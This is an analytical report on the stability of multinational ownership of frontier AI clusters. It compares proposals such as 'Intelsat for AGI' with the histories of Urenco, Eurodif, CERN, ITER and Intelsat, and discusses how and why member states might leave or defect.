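# The stakes of an AI lead and the stability of jointly owned AI clusters

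## What is a jointly owned AI cluster, and what would defecting from it mean?

States sometimes share ownership of a sensitive or very expensive facility. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have enriched uranium through a joint company, Urenco, since the early 1970s, and more than twenty countries share CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In such a consortium, several states or their companies own and govern the facility under a treaty or contract. This spreads the cost and, if the technology is dangerous, can also stop one government from using the facility alone. Some researchers now propose a consortium for the computers that train the most capable artificial intelligence. It would last only while its members preferred it to what they could gain by breaking it, and a large lead in AI might be worth far more than anything a partner could take from a uranium plant.

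An AI cluster is a large group of linked AI chips in one or more data centres. The biggest clusters train and run frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic, an American AI company, pays $1.25 billion a month to rent a cluster called Colossus, according to Anton Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026), an essay on what it would take to build a rival outside the United States. Leicht roughly estimates that such a rival would need 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips over four years and draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, about as much as five or six large nuclear reactors supply.

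A cluster's main product is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, and copying the weights costs next to nothing. The final training run takes only part of the computing time. A lab also needs chips for experiments and for its own AI agents, which by Leicht's account already do much of the work inside the American companies. The experiments and the agents' work produce research results about which methods train better models and which fail. A cluster also runs models for governments and firms, which can send them questions and tasks over a network without holding the weights. The operator can end that access at any moment.

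### Why several states would share one

Few states could pay for a frontier cluster alone. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the fact that middle powers such as France, Canada or South Korea cannot match either leader alone. A state without its own frontier models has to buy access, and the seller's government can withdraw it. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models. Less than two weeks earlier, the company had announced wider access to Mythos for fifteen partner countries, Winter-Levy writes in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026). Washington later lifted the restriction.

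Others want joint ownership because they fear what a single owner could do. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar (2026) consider the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people can do. If AI then improved itself very quickly, they argue, that project could become a de facto world government, and it would be safer with several governments in charge than with one. In their deliberately simple model, each democratic leader has a 20% chance of authoritarian leanings. The risk of an attempt at autocracy is then 20% with one leader in charge, but 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, if four leaders must all conspire.

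That figure holds only if the leaders' leanings are independent and the rules bind them. If any one of the four states could take the facility without the others' help, the risk would be the chance that at least one has such a leader, which is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, compared with 20% for a single owner. The case for sharing therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to defect.

### A concrete design: "Intelsat for AGI"

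MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, worked out a design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium of the 1960s. The design is unfinished, and he has grown more hesitant about it. In the notes to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, he gives more weight than before to the chance that AI research will speed itself up only modestly, and that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. The design is still a useful example because it includes specific numbers.

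The project would have nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would also join because the world's chip industry depends on them. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later. The project would hire one or more AI companies to develop models that the project would own. Members would promise not to use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train any model without the project's approval.

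Votes are allocated according to equity, except that companies may buy shares but get no votes with them. The table shows the effects this exception can have.

| Holder | Equity | Votes if states buy all the shares for sale | Votes if companies buy them all | The same, if states in good standing have no vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 52% | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| Other eight founders together | 15% | 15% | 19.5% | 22.4% |
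| States in good standing | 10% | 10% | 13% | 0 |
| Later buyers | 23% | 23% | 0 | 0 |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include releasing a model's weights, deploying a model, and setting the goals and limits that developers train into it. These need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

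With 52 votes in 100, the United States would need about 15 more to reach two thirds. But if companies bought the whole 23%, states would cast only 77 votes, and the United States' 52 would be just over two thirds. The United States would reach two thirds alone if states cast 78 votes or fewer, so companies would have to hold at least 22 of the 23 points. An open sale would be unlikely to end that way, but the project would begin in roughly that position, because the shares go on sale in stages and unsold shares presumably carry no votes.

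The 10% for states in good standing (those that agree to train no frontier models of their own) may not carry votes either. MacAskill's draft treaty treats influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that a non-member's share brings money but no vote. The United States would then start with 52 of 67 votes, and it would hold two thirds of the votes on its own until other states had bought more than 11 of the 23 points.

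So the founders' test is the main restraint on the largest member. Under it, the United States would need the support of five of its eight partners, however little equity they hold. MacAskill includes the test in his main description but omits it from the draft treaty, where two thirds of the votes is enough. This is probably an oversight, but an awkward one, because major decisions in that draft include amending and enforcing the treaty, and the United States could at times do both alone under the current wording.

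Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. MacAskill favours putting half in the United States because electricity is generally cheaper there than in the other likely founding countries, and because the US government would be more willing to join. He assumes that the project needs the United States and that the US government would not accept a smaller role. He also worries that the US government might take over the data centres once AGI existed, so he proposes kill switches and divided weights to guard against this.

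### What exists at the end of 2026

No group of states jointly owns a frontier AI cluster. The closest example is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which pools money from the EU and participating countries and has deployed twelve supercomputers. The strongest, JUPITER in Germany, ranks fifth in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). That rank is somewhat inflated, since most companies do not enter their AI clusters. JUPITER has about 24,000 AI chips, less than a hundredth of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs.

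The EU's planned "AI gigafactories" would be larger. The tender asks for up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). All seven at their minimum size would have 600,000 chips, a fifth of Leicht's figure, spread over several countries. The states would mostly be customers. Industry-led groups would build and operate the sites, and the EU and member states would jointly buy computing time from them, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Eighteen member states had signed the purchasing agreement when the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform described the call. Open Future counts only about €1 billion from the EU as firm, out of a headline €30 billion. In November EuroHPC moved one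 deadline to February 2027 to give governments time to commit funds, according to an update to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

A newer example is a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment, as the French presidency announced in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). EFAI starts with a little over €1 billion in total and should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The only figure for its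 computing power is 100 million chip-hours a year, enough to keep about 11,400 chips running around the clock. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from a machine-written news summary, Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026).

EFAI is to be an open, non-profit laboratory, and most of the other joint efforts are also open. The EUROPA consortium, which won the European Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge (2026), will build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) called for an "Airbus for AI", an international public-private lab that would give its base models away. The industry group AI Alliance (2026) promotes Project Tapestry, a coalition of organisations, including India's BharatGen, that wants to develop frontier AI together. No member can gain by stealing weights that a venture publishes,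 so these projects will provide little evidence about how stable a closed consortium would be.

Leicht's own plan is the closed kind. The EU, Canada and Australia would spend about $500 billion over four years and own the resulting lab. He expects the United States to lure individual members away with offers such as data-centre investment and exemptions from export controls. He also expects that no cabinet will approve such a sum.

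### Leaving and defecting

A member leaves when it ends its membership lawfully, for instance by giving notice or letting an agreement run out. MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause, but it calls for a permanent settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, and a member could decline to sign it. A member that left would lose its say in decisions and the right to buy frontier chips, while its partners would keep everything they had built.

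A member defects when it breaks the terms of joint ownership for its own advantage. Outvoting its partners is not defection, though the distinction matters much less if one member can amend the treaty alone.

The crudest way to defect is for a host state, a member with a facility on its territory, to seize the equipment there by passing a law or sending in the police. In MacAskill's design, the United States could take half the computing power this way, while each of the other founders could take only the part of the rest that it hosts. The chips are useful even without the project's model weights, since the state that seizes them can train or run other models on them.

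Copying the weights is harder to notice because the original stays in place and the joint project continues. The partners may not find out for some time. The thief needs enough chips of its own to run the copy, and the copy becomes outdated as the project trains better models.

A member could instead run a secret parallel project, using what its scientists learned in the shared one. Such knowledge is hard to contain. Leicht, for example, would staff his project largely with people from the American labs because they would bring unpublished techniques with them. In "Intelsat for AGI", the secret project would break the members' promise about large training runs, and the defector would keep the benefits of membership until someone found out.

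A member can defect without stealing chips or weights by using agreed output for a forbidden purpose. For example, a member with rightful access to a running model might use it to plan cyberattacks or design weapons that the partners had ruled out. MacAskill's draft commits the project to respect the sovereignty of states in good standing, so a member that used the shared model against one of them would be defecting.

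The host or operator can also defect by shutting its partners out of a cluster that it keeps running. The American order of June 2026 showed that one directive to one company can be enough to cut off access, though it was not defection in this sense, because the foreign customers owned no part of Anthropic's models. Leicht thinks the motive was domestic cybersecurity and that officials barely considered the effect on allies. A partner in a joint cluster could lose access in the same way, without anyone having planned to betray it.

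A single act can combine several of these, as when a host seizes a data centre with the weights still loaded on its machines. Whatever the form, the member faces the same comparison. Let *S* be the value of staying, *W* the value of a defection that succeeds, *L* what the member is left with if it fails, and *p* the chance of success. Defection pays when

*p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *L* > *S*.

Suppose staying is worth 10 to a member, and a failed defection leaves it with nothing. The member then does better on average by defecting if its chance of success is above 50% when success is worth 20, or above 1% when success is worth 1,000. The value of staying also depends on what a member expects its partners to do, so staying is worth little to a state that believes another is about to seize the cluster.

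## What could a member of Urenco or Eurodif gain by defecting?

States have jointly owned uranium enrichment plants for more than fifty years, and no member of Urenco has seized a plant or left. One explanation is that the members had little to gain, which fits the fuel the plants sell to power stations but not the material for nuclear weapons that the same machines can make. That material would be very valuable to a state that wants a bomb.

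### Enrichment as a traded service

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that keeps a reactor running, and most reactors need fuel with 3.5% to 5%. An enrichment plant raises the share by spinning uranium gas in fast centrifuges. The heavier isotope, uranium-238, gathers near the wall and uranium-235 near the centre, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth*. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so a plant links many in a cascade.

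Power companies usually send their own uranium to an enrichment company and pay for each separative work unit (SWU), a measure of the effort needed to separate the isotopes. In a history of Urenco, Dirk Bannink of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre critical of nuclear power, estimates that a million SWU a year is enough for about eight large reactors. One large reactor therefore needs about 125,000 SWU a year.

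Urenco's revenue in 2025 was €2.09 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco reports order book at record levels*. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) puts the capacity of its plants at 16.9 million SWU a year at the end of 2012. Dividing revenue by capacity gives roughly €120 per SWU, at which price enrichment for a large reactor would cost around €15 million a year. Both estimates are crude, because the capacity figure is old and Urenco also earns money from other things.

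A state that left Urenco would still have to pay that bill, quite possibly to Urenco. The company had nearly 30% of the world market when Hibbs and Rengifo wrote, and its rivals in France, Russia and China sell the same service. Urenco also sells to countries that own none of it. For example, the French power company EDF signed a 15-year contract worth several billion euros, according to Power Technology's *Urenco signs uranium deal with EDF* (2025). Britain guaranteed a loan so that Ukraine could buy from Urenco, according to the UK government's *UK powers up Ukraine with £210 million nuclear fuel deal*. The owners do not direct who gets the fuel. The Dutch state cannot even see Urenco's contracts, according to a ministerial answer in the Dutch official gazette (Officiële bekendmakingen).

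For much of Urenco's history, buyers had plenty of choice. When it opened its first commercial plants in 1977, world demand was about half of what existing plants could supply, and according to Bannink the company made no profit until 1983. There was another glut around 2020. Buyers have fewer options now, since many Western customers avoid Russian fuel and an American ban on it takes full effect in 2028. A state that left Urenco today might have to wait for fuel or pay more for it, but it could still run its reactors.

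The owners' financial stake is also fairly small. Urenco made a net profit of €248.5 million in 2025, or about €83 million for each third of the shares. In November 2026 the German government was reportedly ready to pay €4 billion for one of those thirds (Nieuws.nl, *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen*, 2026). At that price the whole company is worth about €12 billion ($14 billion), less than Anthropic pays in a year to rent Colossus.

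Urenco's owners have at times been keener to sell than to take more. Britain and the Netherlands each own a third, and two German utilities, RWE and E.ON, share the remaining third. By 2013 Britain wanted to sell to reduce its national debt, and the utilities wanted to sell because Germany was giving up nuclear power. The Dutch government agreed to sell as well, provided that the three governments kept a veto over future share sales and the right to dismiss directors. Hibbs and Rengifo report that likely buyers found these conditions unacceptable, and the sale never happened.

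Leaving is also lawful. The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo, Urenco's founding agreement, in March 1970, and it took effect in July 1971. Since July 1981 any of them has been able to end it with a year's notice. Most observers thought that one departure would end the whole treaty, including the joint controls on secret centrifuge technology. Bannink writes that a threat to leave could therefore force a decision, and gives a dispute over Brazil as an example. The partners had reason to fear losing those controls much more than losing a customer.

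### The same centrifuges can make bomb material

Nuclear weapons usually contain uranium enriched to about 90%. The work needed to reach any level follows from a standard formula. If a plant turns *F* kilograms of feed at concentration *c* into *P* kilograms of product at concentration *a*, and *T* kilograms of waste at concentration *b*, then

SWU = *P* × *V*(*a*) + *T* × *V*(*b*) − *F* × *V*(*c*), where *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)).

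If a plant starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste, it needs about 5 separative work units (SWU) to make a kilogram of 4% reactor fuel and about 193 to make a kilogram of 90% uranium. Most of the difference comes from the larger amount of raw uranium needed for the 90% product. A state that begins with 4% fuel has already done between two thirds and three quarters of the work of enriching to 90%.

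The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb. That amount is contained in about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, which takes about 5,400 SWU to produce. At €120 per SWU, the enrichment for one bomb would cost about €650,000. The enrichment work that supplies a large reactor for a year would be enough for 23 bombs.

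Germany's plant at Gronau has a capacity of 3.4 million SWU a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026). In theory that is enough for more than 600 bombs a year. To make them, the German state would have to take over the plant and reconnect its cascades, and inspectors would very probably notice. Still, Germany has had such a plant on its soil for decades, although it has no nuclear weapons.

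The Treaty of Almelo was supposed to rule out that possibility. *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program*, a legal analysis from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, describes the treaty's main limits and the gaps in them.

| Article | What it forbids or requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| III(1)(a) | Members may not exploit centrifuges commercially outside the consortium | Non-commercial use, such as a government's military plant |
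| VI(1) | Members without nuclear weapons may not use the shared technology for weapons | Weapons use by Britain, which already has them |
| VI(2) | The joint companies may not make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear explosives | Weapons-grade uranium for other purposes, such as submarine fuel |
| VII(1) | All the consortium's plants must be under "appropriate safeguards procedures" | Separate national plants; Britain can also withdraw military material from inspection |

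Under the safeguards, outside inspectors check that nobody is diverting uranium. The IAEA inspects all four of Urenco's sites, one of which is in the United States. Euratom, the European nuclear agency, also inspects the German and Dutch plants, while national regulators cover the British and American ones, according to the Bundesregierung's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der Uranium Enrichment Company* (2026). The German plant, Gronau, is not allowed to ship uranium enriched above 5%.

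The members' circumstances probably mattered as much as the rules. Britain had tested a bomb in 1952 and made military uranium at Capenhurst until 1962. After that the United States supplied the uranium, so Britain had no need to steal it from a joint plant. West Germany had renounced the production of nuclear weapons in 1954, and the partners put its pilot plant in the Netherlands for political reasons. Both West Germany and the Netherlands relied on American protection through NATO, which a secret bomb programme would have put at risk. It is hard to tell how much each circumstance mattered, because they all applied at once.

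The governments later added a technical barrier. Under the Treaty of Cardiff, which they signed with France in 2005, a separate firm called the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) develops and builds the centrifuges. Urenco owns half of ETC, and the French nuclear company now called Orano owns the other half. The staff who run the plants treat the centrifuges as "black boxes" whose design they cannot see. This keeps secrets from new shareholders and foreign customers, but it is less useful against the founders, because each of the three countries hosts part of the firm that holds the designs. Bannink lists ETC sites at Almelo, Capenhurst and Jülich.

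All this came too late to stop A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s and stole centrifuge designs. Pakistan used them for its weapons programme, and the technology later reached Libya and Iran. Iraqi agents also stole centrifuge technology. As far as is publicly known, the most valuable technology taken from an enrichment consortium went to Pakistan, which was never a member. Khan copied the designs, and model weights could be stolen in the same way. Pakistan spent years building centrifuges before the designs were of much use, but a thief that already had the chips could use stolen weights almost immediately.

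### Britain's request of June 2026

British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, which no company sells on the open market. The United States, Britain's only supplier since 1962, stopped producing highly enriched uranium in 1992 and fuels its own naval reactors from old stocks that will eventually run out. In November 2024 Britain announced that it was exploring how to produce military reactor fuel again. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2024) promises to keep within the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to respect Britain's 1995 moratorium on producing material for weapons.

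On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to support this military fuel programme. It was the first time a member had wanted the joint company's help with one.

The Dutch government answered the same day. In *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, foreign minister Berendsen (2026) told parliament that when the partners founded Urenco, Britain had reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence, so Urenco was obliged to cooperate. Berendsen added that the British plan contributed to the collective security of the Netherlands and its allies. An accompanying memo gave no further details, citing the sensitivity of the subject.

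It is unclear whether anyone wrote this reservation down in 1970, but the International Panel on Fissile Materials finds that the treaty leaves room for it and considers two ways Britain could proceed. One is to make submarine fuel at Capenhurst. This might be legal, because the ban in Article VI(2) covers uranium for weapons and not for reactors, but it would use a joint commercial plant for military work, and the panel thinks the partners would be unlikely to approve. The more practical way is for Britain to build its own plant and equip it with ETC's centrifuges. Article III bans only commercial use outside the consortium, and the Treaty of Cardiff adds no limit on what Britain may do with the machines.

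The partners could still refuse to supply the centrifuges. A Joint Committee of the three Almelo governments supervises Urenco and decides by consensus, but it has no explicit power to deny centrifuges to one of its own members. The equivalent committee under the Cardiff treaty, which includes France, has no explicit power to do so either. The partners would have to block the supply through votes inside ETC. Britain owns only a sixth of ETC, through its third of Urenco. Orano owns half, so France could presumably block a decision by itself. The Netherlands and Germany also have a sixth each, and whether either could block a decision alone depends on Urenco's internal voting rules.

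The panel thinks France is very unlikely to object, because its plant uses ETC centrifuges and supplies uranium for French naval reactors. The Dutch letter seems to give consent. Germany had made no public statement by the time of the analysis, and the panel suggests it may have found silence convenient, since private utilities, not the state, hold the German shares. In August, Wyputta (2026) asked in *Deutscher Urananreicherer* whether Berlin could veto Urenco's military role.

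Then in November several newspapers reported that the German government wanted to buy out RWE and E.ON. *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (taz, 2026) reports a geostrategic motive, and its headline summary also suggests a military one. Government sources told the business daily Handelsblatt that the aim was European control of a strategically important fuel producer with a central role in Britain's nuclear deterrent (Stenlund, *Tysklands energiplan*, 2026). *Atomare Rüstung* (Wyputta, 2026) describes criticism of the plan from all sides. Neither the government nor the utilities would comment. If the purchase goes ahead, Berlin will hold the German votes itself and will find it harder to stay silent about how it uses them. It could use them to restrain Britain, or to gain a say in an industry that it now regards as part of Europe's defence.

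The British request does not look like a defection. Britain asked openly, at least one partner agrees that it has the right, and neither treaty forbids a separate military plant. The best argument that it is a defection rests on Article I of the Almelo treaty, which, as quoted in a document in the Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages, commits the members to use the process "on a commercial basis" (in translation). That commitment did not reassure protesters at Almelo, who marched in May 1970 under the slogan "No A-bomb via Almelo". If Britain converted Capenhurst over its partners' objections, they would have good grounds for complaint. A separate plant that the partners agree to equip is better described as the use of a reserved right, or at least of a gap that everyone could see in 1970.

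The partners can be relaxed about Britain's gain because it does them little harm. Britain is their ally, its submarines help to defend them, and it already has nuclear weapons. An AI lead might be different, since a member that used shared research to get far ahead could use its lead against its partners' companies, or against the partners themselves. "Intelsat for AGI" would close the gap that Almelo left, at least on paper, because its limit on training runs applies to anything a member does without the project's approval, whether commercial or military.

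### Eurodif and the loan from Iran

Urenco's history shows what a strong member can do when its partners consent. A minority owner fared much worse in Eurodif, the French-led consortium that built an enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. France founded Eurodif in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Sweden soon left, and Iran took over its 10% stake.

Iran held this 10% stake indirectly, through its 40% share of Sofidif, a Franco-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif. The Shah's government also lent France's Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion towards the plant. In return, Iran could buy a tenth of the output for the many reactors it planned. France held more than half of Eurodif, counting its share of Sofidif, and the plant was in France.

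Iran's revolution came in 1979, the year the plant began production. The new government cancelled the reactors that French companies were to build, stopped paying for enrichment and asked for its loan back. Eurodif claimed compensation for the cancelled orders and asked French courts to freeze the money that France owed Iran. In 1984 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, ruled that a foreign state's immunity need not protect funds it had committed to this kind of commercial venture. France kept the money for years, and Iran received no enriched uranium.

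Each side could therefore say that the other had broken the bargain first. Iran had a weak claim to the fuel while it refused to pay for it. But France did not have to seize anything to prevail early in the dispute, because the plant, the borrowed money and the courts were already in France. A member with a tenth of the shares could not outvote the host or collect its own uranium by force.

France began repaying the loan in 1986 with $330 million and paid another $300 million in 1987. Groups allied with Iran were holding French hostages in Lebanon, so Iran's legal arguments were probably not the only pressure on France. The two governments reached a final settlement in December 1991. Accounts usually put the total repayment at about $1.6 billion, including interest. American consumer prices had doubled between 1975 and 1986 and kept rising, so the repayment was worth less in real terms than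 the $1 billion Iran had lent. Iran kept its indirect stake but never received the fuel.

France's gain from withholding the uranium was modest. At full capacity the plant could produce about 10.8 million SWU a year, so Iran's tenth would have supplied eight or nine large reactors. That share would be worth roughly €130 million a year at today's prices, but enriched uranium was plentiful in the early 1980s and Eurodif had some trouble finding new customers to replace those it lost. France benefited more from not sending nuclear material to a hostile government. Iran's immediate loss was also modest, because its first power reactor did not start up until 2011. A country with running reactors could have stored a few years' fuel in case of such a dispute, whereas a partner in an AI cluster cannot store access to a model that someone else runs.

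The long-term consequences were more serious. Iranian governments have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that they cannot rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium at home. When Iran did so, it used centrifuges derived from designs Khan had stolen from Urenco.

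## Why have members left CERN, ITER and Intelsat?

Enrichment plants are unusual among joint ventures because a partner could use one to make bomb material. Most other ventures produce scientific results or sell a service. These include CERN, ITER, a fusion experiment in southern France, and Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites. Some members of these ventures have left or tried to, and others have built their own systems alongside the shared one. They usually did so to save money or to be in charge.

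### CERN gives its results away

CERN's 25 members pay according to their national income. CERN's scale of contributions puts the total for 2026 at 1.23 billion Swiss francs, with Germany paying the most, 252 million, and Estonia the least, 2 million. Each member has one vote on the governing council. The founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available, so states that pay nothing can read the same papers as members.

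Outsiders have to wait for the data behind CERN's papers. Teams at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's main accelerator, aim to start releasing usable data within five years of the end of a run. CERN (2020) warns in its open data policy that outside scientists will lack the "tacit knowledge" the teams built up over decades, and that the rawest data are of little use without it. So a member country mostly gets jobs and training for its scientists, a say in what CERN builds next, and early access to data.

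Membership also brings contracts for industry, but countries have stayed in CERN even when their firms won fewer than the government wanted. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists 18 of the 25 members, including Germany and Britain, as "poorly balanced" on supply contracts for 2026–27, meaning their firms win too little business relative to what the country pays.

Switzerland, where CERN has its seat, would have little reason to seize the laboratory. It already receives the results, and it owes 46.5 million francs for 2026. If it expelled its partners and kept the accelerators running as they do now, it would have to pay about 26 times as much.

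CERN's convention makes leaving easy but gives a departing member no money back. A member gives written notice, and its membership ends at the close of the following financial year. If CERN dissolves, only the remaining members share any surplus. A state that joins late must contribute to what the others have already spent on equipment, so a country that leaves and returns may have to help pay for machines built in its absence.

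Yugoslavia, a founding member of CERN, left in 1961 for financial reasons, according to LHC Closer's *CERN Timeline*. Spain joined that year and was soon struggling to pay. CERN reduced Spain's contribution by 50% for 1964, 35% for 1965 and 20% for 1966, according to CERN's *Spain quits*. Spain asked for another 35% reduction from 1967 onwards, but the finance committee refused. Spain gave notice, then asked the council to suspend it while the government looked for a way to stay. In June 1969, Spain wrote that it had found none. Its membership had formally ended on 31 December 1968.

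When Spain left CERN, its government said it could not afford its share of a budget that was rising to pay for a new accelerator, according to Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982). When Spain applied to return, CERN expected its budget to stay flat after inflation for four years. CERN's *Spain rejoins* calls the return in 1983 a "renaissance" for particle physics in Spain. CERN is not a neutral judge, and the national particle physics programme that Spain began the same year may also have contributed. But Spain evidently found membership worth having once it could pay, and it is now CERN's fifth-largest contributor.

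Austria nearly left CERN in 2009. In May its science minister, Johannes Hahn, proposed ending membership at the end of 2010 (CERN, 2009). Austria was paying €16 million a year according to *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (Physics Today, 2009), or about €20 million according to *Austria performs U-turn over CERN pull-out* (Banks, 2009). This contribution was only about 2% of CERN's budget, but 70% of what Austria spent on international cooperation in the natural sciences. Hahn wanted the money for research grants and five smaller projects, including the European Southern Observatory and an X-ray laser in Hamburg. His ministry still hoped to send doctoral students to CERN.

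Austrian physicists were appalled by the plan to leave CERN. Christian Fabjan, the head of the country's Institute of High Energy Physics, predicted that the field would fade away in Austria within five to ten years, and more than 32,000 people signed a petition. Less than two weeks after the announcement, Chancellor Werner Faymann said that his party's ministers would not vote to leave, which ended the plan because the cabinet had to be unanimous.

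Hahn was ready to take Austria out of CERN just before the LHC was due to start its experiments that autumn. A member hoping to leave with something valuable would have waited until the machine worked. Austria would see the published results either way, so Hahn faced the same temptation as any CERN member, which is to save the fee and let others pay.

In Russia's case, CERN ended the relationship. Russia had never been a member, only an observer with a cooperation agreement. CERN's council suspended its observer status after the invasion of Ukraine, and in December 2023 decided to let the agreement lapse on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023). CERN lost Russia's contribution of 2.3 million francs a year towards running the experiments, which was less than 0.2% of what its members pay, and equipment worth 50 million francs that Russia had promised for upgrades, according to Physics Today's *With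 no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

About a thousand scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the war. Several hundred came from an international institute near Moscow, which has its own agreement with CERN and could continue existing work. Around 90 other scientists found jobs with European or American institutions and stayed. About 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to their data for a year. The teams at CERN transferred the Russians' tasks and know-how to the remaining institutes, so much of what the Russians knew about the experiments stayed in Geneva. The scientists who went home still took their skills with them, and one physicist quoted by Physics Today worried that young Russians might use theirs for military work.

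### ITER lets a member go, but not its debts

ITER is meant to produce a "burning" plasma, a gas kept hot mostly by its own fusion reactions. The United States was one of the original partners, but in 1998, while ITER was still being designed, Congress ordered the Department of Energy to withdraw. Cost was a large part of the reason. Physics Today's *US plans to rejoin ITER collaboration* (2003) puts ITER's expected cost at $10 billion. Issues in Science and Technology's *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D* reports that the American fusion budget had fallen to $232 million a year, from a peak of about $600 million in the late 1970s (in 1995 dollars). Even a tenth of ITER's cost would have taken more than four years of that budget.

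Europe, Japan and Russia kept working on the design and made it somewhat less ambitious, according to the National Academies. The expected cost fell to about $5 billion. In January 2003, President Bush announced that the United States would rejoin. The American Institute of Physics's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003) gives cost and management as the reasons it had left. During its absence, the United States worked on its own fusion project, which the Department of Energy then planned to cancel in favour of ITER, according to CORDIS's *US to pin its nuclear fusion hopes on ITER*.

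Leaving ITER worked out fairly well for the United States. It missed about five years of design work and rejoined after the project's price had halved. Its departure may even have helped bring the price down. But it gained no advantage over its partners, because no machine had been built that it could take and the other members continued without it.

The full treaty, which the partners signed in November 2006, makes leaving harder (European Union, 2006). No party may withdraw during the treaty's first ten years. After that, any party may give notice except Euratom, the European nuclear community, which counts as the host. A party that leaves must still pay its whole share of the construction cost and, if the machine is already running, its share of the cost of dismantling it.

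ITER's rules on inventions make it hard for a member to get ahead by leaving. Each member must give all the others a licence to anything it invents in its work for ITER. The licence is free and irrevocable for publicly funded fusion research, and for commercial fusion the other members must get terms at least as good as those offered to anyone else. All these licences survive a withdrawal, so both the departing member and the remaining ones can keep using what the project has learned. Trade secrets that a company brings in from outside have more protection, and the other members may have to pay for them.

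These rules have not made the United States a reliable payer. It promised about 9% of the construction cost, mostly as hardware, according to GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014), an audit for Congress. Starting with fiscal year 2015, Senator Lamar Alexander wrote three annual spending bills in a row that ordered withdrawal, although the treaty allowed none before the end of 2016. The House of Representatives got the money restored in at least two of those years, according to Physics Today's *The US should remain in the ITER project for now*. By 2017 the United States had contributed $1.1 billion to a project then expected to cost $22 billion, and its yearly payments had never come close to its share, AIP reported. A member can save money much more easily by paying late than by leaving, and it keeps its seat.

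The main argument for staying was that no other machine could do the job. If the United States left, it would have to design, license and build its own. Several companies already train frontier AI models, though, so a state that left a jointly owned cluster might be able to buy or rent what it needs.

### Intelsat's members built their own satellites

Intelsat had more commercial value than either laboratory and is the model for MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI". Rose Hadshar and MacAskill tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States led in satellite technology in the early 1960s and could have built a network alone, but it chose a shared one, largely to win friends in the Cold War and to keep the telephone company AT&T from creating a monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European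 states, Canada, Japan and Australia. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had set up, managed the system.

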